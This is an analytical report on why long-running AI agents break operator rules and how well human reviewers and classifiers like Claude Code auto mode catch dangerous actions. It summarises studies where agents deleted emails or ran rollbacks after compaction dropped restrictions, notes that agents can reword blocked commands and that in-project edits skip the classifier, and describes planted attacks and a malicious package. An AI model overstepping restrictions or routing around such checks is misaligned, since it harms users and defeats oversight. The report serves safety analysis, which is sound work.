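Failures in Gamage's data increased with the amount of text in the context, while the number of turns made no measurable difference, so context length is probably the better thing to track. It is unknown whether compliance with a ban on revealing passwords would decline as quickly as compliance with a ban on bullet points.

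One possible explanation is that a rule gets a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Shen and colleagues show mathematically when this would happen, but they don't test it in their experiments. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) treats similar lapses as a failure to apply rules that the model still remembers. If that is right, asking an agent to recite its rules would not show whether it is about to break one.

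### When a violation becomes certain

Shen and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents that face an endless series of risky decisions. Suppose that, after every possible history without a violation, the chance of a violation at the k-th risky decision is at least εₖ. If the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … grows without limit, the agent will eventually commit a violation with probability 1.

The proof has four steps:

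1. The chance of getting past decision k without a violation is at most 1 − εₖ times the chance of getting past decision k − 1.
2. The chance of getting past the first n decisions is therefore at most (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ).
3. Because 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)).
4. If the sum grows without limit, this bound goes to zero.

The decisions don't have to be independent, because each hₖ already takes the whole history into account.

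Some risk at every decision does not make an eventual violation certain. Suppose that the risk is 1/2 at the first decision, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. These risks shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds 1. The chance of having no violation is 50% after one decision, 37.5% after two and 32.8% after three, and it levels off at 28.9%, so more than a quarter of such agents would never commit a violation.

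If the risk shrinks more slowly, for example from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the chance of no violation after n decisions is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … = 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero as n grows.

| Risk at the k-th decision | Sum of the risks | No violation after 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no limit | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1/(k + 1) | no limit | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1/2ᵏ | 1 | 28.9% | 28.9% | 28.9% |

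The theorem holds even if the rate doesn't rise. A growing context matters here only if it keeps the risk from shrinking too quickly for the theorem to apply. The theorem is relevant mainly to agents with no planned end, since most other runs finish or stop safely before a violation occurs.

The experiment does not show that the theorem's condition holds for GPT-5.5, because the 12.4% is an average over scenarios, while εₖ must be a lower bound after every violation-free history. The average would be about the same if GPT-5.5 always failed in an eighth of the scenarios and never in the rest, but an agent working in one of the safe scenarios would then stay safe however long it ran. The clustered failures suggest that GPT-5.5's failure rate does vary between scenarios, though less sharply than in this example.

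### Summaries that leave out the rules

When the context gets too long, most harnesses have a model summarise the older part, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called compaction. A summary can describe the goal, progress and next steps well enough for the agent to finish the task without mentioning what the agent must not do.

Ying and colleagues ran experiments that imitate a bad summary by removing the operator's restrictions. The main experiment combined three factors, each present or absent: pressure to finish, a summary without the restrictions, and an available forbidden action. Five models each worked on six kinds of task, five times under each of the eight combinations, for 1,200 runs in total. The next table combines the runs with and without pressure.

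| Restrictions | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

Losing the restrictions made violations about six times as common, but agents that could still read the restrictions also broke them in 9.3% of runs. Pressure had a smaller effect. When the restrictions were missing and the forbidden action was available, pressure raised the violation rate from 49% to 61%, though one of the five models had slightly fewer violations under pressure.

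Another 500 runs covered ten more kinds of task, with the restrictions included in the summary in half of the runs. In one task, the operator asked the agent to prepare the rollback of a failed software release but not to carry it out. If a check failed, the agent was to wait for the release owner. When the summary included the goal of restoring the service and the option of a rollback but not the restriction, the agent carried out the rollback. When the summary included the restriction, the same model asked the release owner for permission.

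In the last 100 of their 1,800 runs, Ying and colleagues tested four of the ten kinds of task with summaries that kept the restrictions. There were no violations, just as with the full conversation, so compaction alone did not cause them. When the summary left the restrictions out, the violation rate on these four tasks was 87%. That is too high as a general estimate because these tasks had the highest violation rates of the ten, and both the ranking and the 87% come from the same runs. The average over all ten was 62%.

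Ying and colleagues deliberately left rules out of the summaries, so their results can't show how often real summaries drop a rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In their first test, they told an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. The test imitates a February 2026 incident in which the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite an instruction to confirm before acting.

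No agent deleted anything in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, when a message told the agents to continue, they deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Agents violated it in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar difference in 81 compacted runs, with no violations in the 18 where the rule survived and a 40% violation rate in the other 63.

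In the larger tests by Wang and colleagues, compaction kept on average only 17% of the instructions they had inserted into long conversations. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 restrictions taken from real software issues. Far more instructions survived in shorter conversations. In one of the three sets of conversations, about 90% survived when the length was 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000.

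The most direct evidence of a rising rate is Chen's test of repeated compaction, in which the violation rate rose from 0% before the first summary to 78% after the fourth. Chen used very short summaries, which lose more rules. In a separate test, cutting the summary word limit from 300 to 15 raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%.

A simple model shows how compaction affects the hazard rate. Suppose an agent breaks a rule at 1% of risky decisions while the rule is in its context and at 40% once the rule is gone. Each summary has a 70% chance of keeping the rule, which is optimistic given the results of Wang and colleagues. The agent makes one risky decision after each summary.

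| Summaries so far | Violation-free runs that still have the rule | Chance of a violation at the next decision | Runs with a violation after that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 70% | 13% | 14% |
| 2 | 56% | 18% | 29% |
| 3 | 47% | 22% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 24% | 58% |

If the rule had stayed in the context, the total risk over five decisions would have been 5%. The third column rises gradually because it is an average over runs. In a single run, the risk stays at 1% until a summary drops the rule, then jumps to 40%. The average levels off at about 31% because runs that lose the rule soon contain a violation, and the runs still without a violation are more likely to have kept the rule. A test that ended before the first summary would measure a constant rate of 1%.

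### Agents that lose the thread

An agent's own mistakes also stay in its context. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models that see their earlier errors make more errors, and keeping only the most recent turns reduces the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that larger models are no less prone to this, but that the effect disappears when a model reasons before it answers. The effect is therefore probably a minor cause of failure for agents that reason before acting. Discarding old turns can also remove the rules from the context, and it led to violations in 38% of Chen's runs, the highest rate of four compaction methods.

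In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) looked for a more dramatic change that they call meltdown, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to repeat itself, contradict what it has seen or invent results. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times with a plain harness and three times with one that provided a notebook, which gave 23,392 completed runs. The next table gives the results for the plain harness.

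| Time a human would need | Average success, ten models | Meltdowns, DeepSeek V3 | Meltdowns, MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 10% | 7% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 51% | 5% | 4% |
| 2 hours or more | 52% | 19% | 13% |

Khanal and colleagues detect meltdowns from the variety of tools an agent uses. If pᵢ is the share of the last five tool calls that used tool i, the entropy of those calls is

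H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A run counts as a meltdown once H, the entropy of the tools used in five calls, exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier. H is 0 bits if all five calls used the same tool, at most 1.52 with three different tools, and 1.92 with four, so a meltdown requires at least four different tools.

The entropy of an agent's tool use is a poor measure of incoherence. A coding agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests may count as melting down because it has used four different tools. An agent that repeatedly runs the same failing command has an entropy of zero, although Khanal and colleagues describe such loops as a typical meltdown. They have not yet compared the measure with hand-labelled runs.

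On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates but were also among the most successful models. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that they sometimes lose control of. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider range of tools. A longer run also has more sets of five calls that could cross the threshold, so the higher meltdown rates on the longest tasks don't prove that the hazard rate rises.

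Khanal and colleagues' averages for long tasks contradict another of their conclusions, that success falls faster than a constant failure rate per step would predict. If long tasks have four times as many steps as short ones, as they assume, constant rates for each of the ten models would give an average success rate of 46% on the long tasks, but the observed rate was 51%. They attribute the supposed extra failures to errors that cluster in the same runs, but at a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs without any error.

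Longer runs may also fail more often because hard tasks take longer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 coding agents it examined ran longer on harder tasks. Khanal and colleagues also measured failed tasks and did not record whether agents in meltdown did anything forbidden. The case for meltdown as a cause of violations is therefore much weaker than the case for lost rules.

### Reminders and checks

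Putting a rule back into the context makes the agent less likely to attempt a violation. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, repeating the rule at the right moment cut GPT-5.5's rate from 12.4% to 1.0%. Repetition worked less well in the inbox test by Wang and colleagues, where agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user repeated the instruction, possibly because the summary had already changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

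A harness can repeat every rule at the right moment, which people can't be expected to do. Chen had the harness store the rules separately and add them word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and lowered the violation rate across seven models from 30% to 0%. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of the permitted tasks. Wang and colleagues had a small model pick out the user's restrictions as they came in and append them to each summary, which preserved over 90% of the restrictions.

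Giving the agent a notebook is not an adequate substitute. Khanal and colleagues found that a notebook improved none of the ten models' results on long tasks and worsened six. They did not test whether a notebook helped agents remember prohibitions.

Other fixes block the agent's unsafe actions without changing its inclinations. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes software that stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks every planned movement of a robot arm against that position. The check works the same way however long the conversation gets.

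Shen and colleagues compared both approaches on Qwen3.5-4B. One stored the user's rules and added the relevant ones when a task resumed. The other checked each proposed action against the stored rules and either blocked it or first carried out the missing step, such as making the backup.

| Protection | Safe completions | Unsafe completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Rule added to the request | 76.3% | 4.3% |
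| Check before each action | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

If the two components had failed independently, about 0.3% of runs with both would have been unsafe. The actual rate was 1.9% (two of the 103 scenarios) in each of the five repetitions. Both components use the same stored rules, so if the first step missed a rule or got it wrong, both components would fail.

A reminder lowers the risk at each decision, but the sum of the risks in the theorem can still grow without limit. A check that never fails reduces the risk to zero for the actions it covers. But an agent that has lost the rule will keep proposing forbidden actions, and any that the check doesn't cover will take effect. For a run without a planned end, it makes sense to use reminders for all rules and checks for the actions that would do the most damage.

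### From scripted scenarios to real runs

The rates in these experiments apply to situations that researchers designed to be risky. To estimate a rate for real work, an operator would have to multiply the 55% that Ying and colleagues found by the fraction of decisions where both the restrictions are missing and a tempting forbidden action is available. If the restrictions are missing at three-quarters of decisions and such an action is available at one in a hundred, the result is about 0.4% per decision. None of these studies measured how often real agents encounter such an action.

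Real rates may be lower for several reasons. Some harnesses never compact the system message, where operators put their standing instructions, and Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there. Compaction also raised violations by only 6 percentage points for widely shared norms that most models follow anyway, such as not disclosing personal data, compared with 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit. Finally, the experiments used small or older models, and Ying and colleagues found violation rates from 30% to 92% across models on the same ten kinds of task.

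Other differences could make real runs more dangerous. Shen and colleagues put 6,000 tokens of small talk between the rule and the decision, and tested one sensitive action per scenario. An agent that works overnight can accumulate far more text, most of it about the task, and may face dozens of sensitive actions after several rounds of compaction.

Chen's results suggest that the problem also occurs with summaries produced by existing software, not only with specially written ones. When LangMem, a library for agent memory, did the summarising, DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%. GLM-5.1 had no violations when it wrote its own summaries in Chen's main experiment, so an operator who changes the summariser needs to measure the violation rate again even if the agent stays the same.

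## How often people and automatic checks catch a dangerous action

The tables for the basic model assumed that every safeguard misses one hazard in ten, however long the agent has been running. In tests with coding agents, miss probabilities have ranged from a few per cent to more than 80%. They depend on who or what does the checking, which actions reach the check and, for people, how many prompts they have already answered.

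### One dangerous command among routine prompts

For its August 2026 comparison of people and auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

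The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The miss probability *m* was therefore about 0.86 for the testers and 0.11 for the classifier. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed.

With this many cases, sampling error is about two percentage points in either direction, so the test's set-up is a bigger source of doubt than the sample size. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and an engineer would probably check a command aimed at the company's database more carefully. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real dangerous commands are often harder to recognize. If the vendor reused a small number of commands, the classifier's 89% is also based on fewer independent verdicts than the number of cases suggests.

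People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers and don't track anyone's attention over time. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts and so make up more of the late group. The catch rate would then fall even if nobody became less attentive, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks can make a failure rate appear to fall. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

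Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts and suspects that many click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show this, because users would also approve 97% if 3% of prompts deserved a refusal and they refused exactly those. OpenAI's Auto-review, a comparable automatic reviewer for Codex, approved 99.1% of real requests inside OpenAI but denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which is better evidence that they approve permission prompts reflexively, although they may reject a plan only because they want a different one.

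### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many harmless ones. Some users go further and turn the requests off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, where the person's miss probability is 1. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other sessions, and such commands were equally common in both groups, the average catch rate across all sessions would be about 10%.

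Paying attention doesn't help a user catch a dangerous action if the approval prompt doesn't show the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine even when the script contains harmful code.

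Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that among those who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so awareness probably doesn't cause the carelessness.

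*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. Approval of code written by humans declined over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during that time, and their code may have improved. The study didn't measure how much of the approved code was faulty, so it can't show that the miss probability rose.

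Psychological research dating back to the 1940s, reviewed in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), has found that people detect fewer brief targets the longer they watch for them. This does not happen in every task. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. After 200 cases without a break, the experts detected cancers as reliably as at the start and recalled fewer women for further tests (3.2% instead of 4.7%). But they chose their own pace and breaks, and looking for cancer was their whole job, whereas a programmer answers permission prompts in the middle of other work.

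Dangerous prompts may also be easy to miss because they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, observers demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. In individual experiments, making targets rarer has alone raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%.

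If permission prompts work the same way, rest alone won't restore a reviewer's catch rate, but planting harmless copies of dangerous commands might. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. Airports already add simulated weapons to X-ray images. An operator who planted commands would also learn each reviewer's miss probability.

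Reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of how often they catch faults. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault passed the automatic checks, participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

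People seemed to be more alert for a short time after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer's miss probability depends on recent events as well as on time.

### A tiring reviewer in the risk formula

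If the miss probability depends only on time, the missed hazards still form a Poisson process, but its rate is now λ(t)m(t). Assuming as before that every missed hazard causes harm, the expected number of accidents by time T is

H = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) m(t) dt

which equals the expected number of accidents by time T if every missed hazard causes harm.

Take the illustrative agent with 0.2 hazards per hour, and suppose that it sends its reviewer ten prompts an hour. The reviewer reaches the fiftieth prompt after five hours. If the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% during that time and then stays there, the miss probability is

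m(t) = 0.83 + 0.024t for the first five hours, and 0.95 afterwards

The expected number of accidents is 0.2 × (0.83 × 5 + 0.012 × 25) = 0.89 over the first five hours, and each later hour adds 0.19. The next table compares this reviewer with several others. The careful reviewers are hypothetical. One of them has a catch rate that falls in the same proportion as the testers', from 95% to 28%.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Expected accidents in 1 hour | In 8 hours | In 40 hours |
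|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.20 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Tester who tires | 17% falling to 5% | 0.17 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Tester who doesn't | 13.6% | 0.17 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Careful person who tires | 95% falling to 28% | 0.02 | 0.82 | 5.4 |
| Careful person who doesn't | 95% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

Fatigue makes little difference to the testers' results because they miss most dangerous actions even when fresh. Their miss probability rises only from 0.83 to 0.95. For the careful person it rises from 0.05 to 0.72, and an eight-hour run has ten times as many expected accidents as it would with a reviewer who stayed alert. On these assumptions, the careful person is better than the classifier for less than the first half hour.

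When the person checking the agent's actions tires, the risk of an accident depends on when hazards arise. Suppose an agent is connected to a live database for five minutes, during which hazards arise at a rate of 6 per hour. With the careful person who tires, the risk of an accident in those five minutes is 3% at the start of the run and 30% after five hours. Multiplying the average hazard rate by the average miss probability ignores this difference, so it underestimates the risk whenever the dangerous work tends to come late.

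Operators can slow the decline by asking less often, if fatigue depends on the number of prompts rather than the number of hours. With one prompt an hour instead of ten, the careful person's expected accidents over eight hours fall from 0.82 to 0.17. This works only if the person still sees the dangerous actions.

These calculations don't cover a reviewer who wakes up after each visible failure, because that reviewer's miss probability follows no fixed schedule.

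### How the classifier reaches a verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier. Fixed rules allow actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project also go through because the user can review them later with version control. The classifier checks most of the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

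The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and malicious text in a file can't reach it directly. However, the classifier also lacks context. In the customer database example, the agent found the live address in a configuration file. A classifier of this kind would see the address in the delete command, but not the lines in the file that might identify it as the live shop.

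The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again in the second stage, reasoning step by step before deciding. If the action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This limit matters when an agent rewords a blocked command and tries again. If verdicts were independent and each had a 0.11 probability of missing a dangerous action, the action would get through within three tries 30% of the time and within twenty tries 90% of the time.

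Claude Code originally stopped the agent at this limit in runs with nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current *Permission modes* documentation, the agent now keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run. In the competing-hazards model, this removes one way for a run to end and allows further attempts. The documentation also specifies that Claude Code denies an action if the classifier returns no verdict, so an outage reduces how much work the agent finishes but doesn't let dangerous commands through.

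The classifier doesn't get tired, but the transcript it reads changes during a run. It treats a user's instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block. But it looks for these instructions in the transcript at every check, and compaction can remove them. Both the agent and its reviewer could lose the engineer's instruction to show the list before deleting anything. The flat catch rate in August probably doesn't cover this case, because the planted commands were dangerous regardless of what the user had written. Other monitoring models differ in how well they handle long transcripts, and *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that their accuracy on short transcripts didn't predict how well they handled long ones.

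### Why one test finds 11% and another 81%

The highest miss rate for auto mode comes from an independent stress test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the exact targets or the acceptable risk unclear. The tasks were routine maintenance, such as cleaning up old branches of a code repository or cancelling a job.

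| Test of auto mode in 2026 | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| March, real actions by agents at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| March, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| April, Ji and colleagues' ambiguous instructions | 142 | 81% |
| August, commands planted among routine prompts | 1,053 | 11% |

The 17% is the only one of these figures that comes from dangerous actions in real work, but it rests on about nine misses. For a share p̂ observed in n cases, an approximate 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

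[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With nine misses in 52 cases, the interval for the miss rate is 9% to 30%. If this classifier were the illustrative agent's only safeguard, the risk of an accident in 40 hours could be between 53% and 91%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

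In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't authorise overwriting the code's shared history. Ji and colleagues built their whole test around uncertainty about what the user has authorised.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the stress test, gives the counts behind the 81%. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of those through. Many had never reached the classifier. If *u* is the share of dangerous actions that skip the check, and *c* is the classifier's miss probability for the others, the overall miss probability is

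m = u + (1 − u)c

The published rates imply that 51 of the 142 unsafe actions were file edits inside the project, which nobody reviewed, so *u* was 36%. The classifier missed 64 of the remaining 91, so *c* was 70%. If the classifier had missed 17% of those 91, the overall miss rate would still have been 47%. Unchecked edits explain almost half of the gap between 17% and 81%, and harder cases explain the rest. In the clean-up of old files, where auto mode missed 93%, agents often edited state files directly when the expected command-line tool was unavailable. Such edits may be less common in a real workplace with working tools.

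Among the actions it did review, the classifier blocked 27 of 91 unsafe ones (30%) and 22 of 69 safe ones (32%), so blocking three in ten at random would have worked about as well.

The tests also count different things as dangerous. In August, a command counted only if it was clearly dangerous. Ji and colleagues counted any change beyond what the user had authorised. A Claude model labelled these changes, with some human verification. Because the instructions were deliberately vague, reasonable people could disagree about some of the labels. Some of the unsafe edits would also be easy to undo.

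The 81% applies to an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and added rules, but ordinary edits inside the project still skip the check. Anthropic made one round of changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety start-up, planted attacks in coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

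An operator has to weight these figures by how often each kind of hazard will arise in the agent's work. If 90% of the hazards resemble the planted commands and 10% resemble the ambiguous ones, the overall miss probability is 18%, and the ambiguous hazards account for nearly half of the misses.

Data from real sessions also suggest that the August experiment overstates the practical difference between people and the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a ratio of 2.6. The miss probabilities from the experiment would give a ratio of about 8 if hazards were equally common in both groups. Perhaps people are more careful with their own projects, or give agents riskier work in auto mode. Looking only at flagged sessions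 could also distort the ratio in either direction.

### Trading misses for false alarms

An imperfect reviewer can catch more dangerous actions if it also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's March results show this tradeoff for the two stages of the classifier. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees.

| | False alarms | Missed real actions | Missed synthetic data leaks |
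|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A 40-hour run of the illustrative agent has 2,800 tool calls and eight hazards on average. The first stage alone would raise 238 false alarms and miss 0.5 hazards, while both stages together would raise 11 false alarms and miss 1.4 hazards. The second stage therefore avoids about 270 false alarms for each additional accident it allows, which is a bad trade-off if the accident would be the loss of a production database.

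The share of dangerous actions stopped depends heavily on who reviews the actions the first stage flags. Passing them to the second stage stops 83% of dangerous actions, whereas passing them to people like the August testers, who catch 13.6%, would stop only 13%. After a false alarm in auto mode, the agent usually finds another way, which takes one retry.

Users may also switch off a check that interrupts them too often. For this reason, OpenAI accepted a slightly lower catch rate for its automatic code reviewer. In a rough calculation from the March numbers, a strict check that misses 6.6% becomes worse than a lenient one that misses 17% once more than 11% of users turn the strict one off, assuming everyone keeps the lenient one on.

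Adjusting the threshold can't help when a dangerous command looks exactly like a harmless one. Willison (2026), a software developer, gives the example of a malicious package whose instructions tell an agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks ordinary, but the program it fetches sends the user's data to an attacker. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

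A reviewer with better information can reduce both kinds of error. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A separate model then reads a report of what the command did and decides whether to keep the changes. When the harmful behaviour was hidden inside the tools that the commands invoked, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of the same tasks.

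## Late detection, recovery and actions that cannot be undone

The basic model counts every hazard that gets past the safeguards as an accident, but there is often still time to repair the damage. The database agent, for example, could restore the deleted rows before the shop's first customer logged in.

### A race between harm and repair

We can describe this part of a run with four states: safe, hazardous, repaired and accident. A run starts safe and becomes hazardous when a dangerous action gets past every safeguard. It then moves either to the accident state, where it stays, or to the repaired state, from which work continues as before.

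Suppose that harm arrives at rate α while the run is hazardous, and that detection and repair together finish at rate δ. In any short stretch of length Δ, the hazardous state ends in harm with probability αΔ and in repair with probability δΔ. Harm therefore comes first with probability

P(accident) = α / (α + δ)

If α is 1 per hour and repair takes five minutes on average, δ is 12 per hour and the chance of an accident is 1/13, or about 8%. If repair takes an hour on average, the chance is 50%.

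Some hazards leave no time for a race. A password posted on a public page may be copied within seconds. If a share *q* of missed hazards causes harm immediately, the formula becomes

P(accident) = q + (1 − q) α / (α + δ)

| Average time to detect and repair | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 17% | 35% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 89% | 90% | 92% |

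Faster repair cannot lower the probability that a miss causes harm below *q*. With one safeguard layer, the illustrative agent has a 55% risk of an accident in 40 hours if every miss causes harm. With *q* = 0.1 and five-minute repairs, this risk falls to 13%. Instant repair would lower it only to 7.7%, the same risk as with a second safeguard layer.

Detection and repair are separate steps, and speeding up the slower one helps more. If detection takes an hour on average and repair five minutes, the chance of an accident is 54% for α = 1 and q = 0. Making repair instant lowers this to 50%, while halving the detection time lowers it to 38%.

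The average repair time can also be misleading, because the formula assumes that δ is constant. If every repair took exactly an hour, the chance of an accident would be 63% instead of 50%. If nine out of ten repairs took a minute and the tenth took ten hours, the average would still be about an hour, but the chance would be only 11%. An operator should record how long each repair took, not only the mean.

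### The road-hazard model

Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) present the fullest worked model of this kind, for self-driving cars, in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*. The model has six states: no hazard, false alarm, hazard detected on time, hazard overlooked, hazard detected late, and accident. A late detection may still end in a crash. Using drone recordings of German motorways, they estimated that a car meets a hazard about every 18 seconds.

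They then calculated the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours (more than a year) of non-stop driving, assuming that hazards detected on time never cause accidents.

| Chance of overlooking a hazard | Chance of an accident in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 2% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 10 in 10,000 | over 30% |

The last step is too large to come only from overlooking more hazards, because overlooking twice as many can at most double the risk. The paper lists two values for the chance that a late detection ends in a crash, 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000. The risk in the last row would be about 18% with 1 in 10,000 and about 31% with 2 in 10,000, so that row probably uses the higher value.

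Lengthening the time for which the car overlooks a hazard, even tenfold, made no visible difference, because the model applies the same crash probability at the end of that time however long it lasted. In a model where harm could occur at any moment before repair, a delay four times as long would roughly quadruple the risk, as long as the risk is small. The result is therefore not evidence that late detection is harmless, for cars or for agents.

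The 2025 version of the model includes a study of late detection, but Popov and colleagues again used the same delays in all the main comparisons. They varied the failure rate of the driving policy, the software that decides how the car responds. Cutting that rate to a tenth reduced the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours from 1.8% to 0.6%. If the risk changes linearly with the failure rate, about 0.5% would remain even with a perfect policy, because the car would still fail to detect some hazards.

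The largest risk in the 2022 model comes from hazards that the car detects on time. The car meets about 1.8 million hazards in 9,100 hours and detects nearly all of them. If its response to detected hazards fails once in a million times, the chance of an accident in that period exceeds 80%. Early detection is of little use if the response goes wrong, and AI agents often respond wrongly.

### How well agents recover

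Unlike a car, a program can save its state at a checkpoint and return to it later, which is called a rollback. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can only partly restore. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the working environment together, so that the context doesn't include changes that no longer exist. It also keeps notes from the abandoned attempt, because an agent without them might repeat its mistake. Such notes can be out of date after the rollback, so *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates lessons that remain valid from facts about the abandoned attempt.

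Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo what it has done on other people's servers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which restoring a checkpoint could lead to a double payment. After the restore, the agent may write a slightly different payment request from the original, which the server treats as new.

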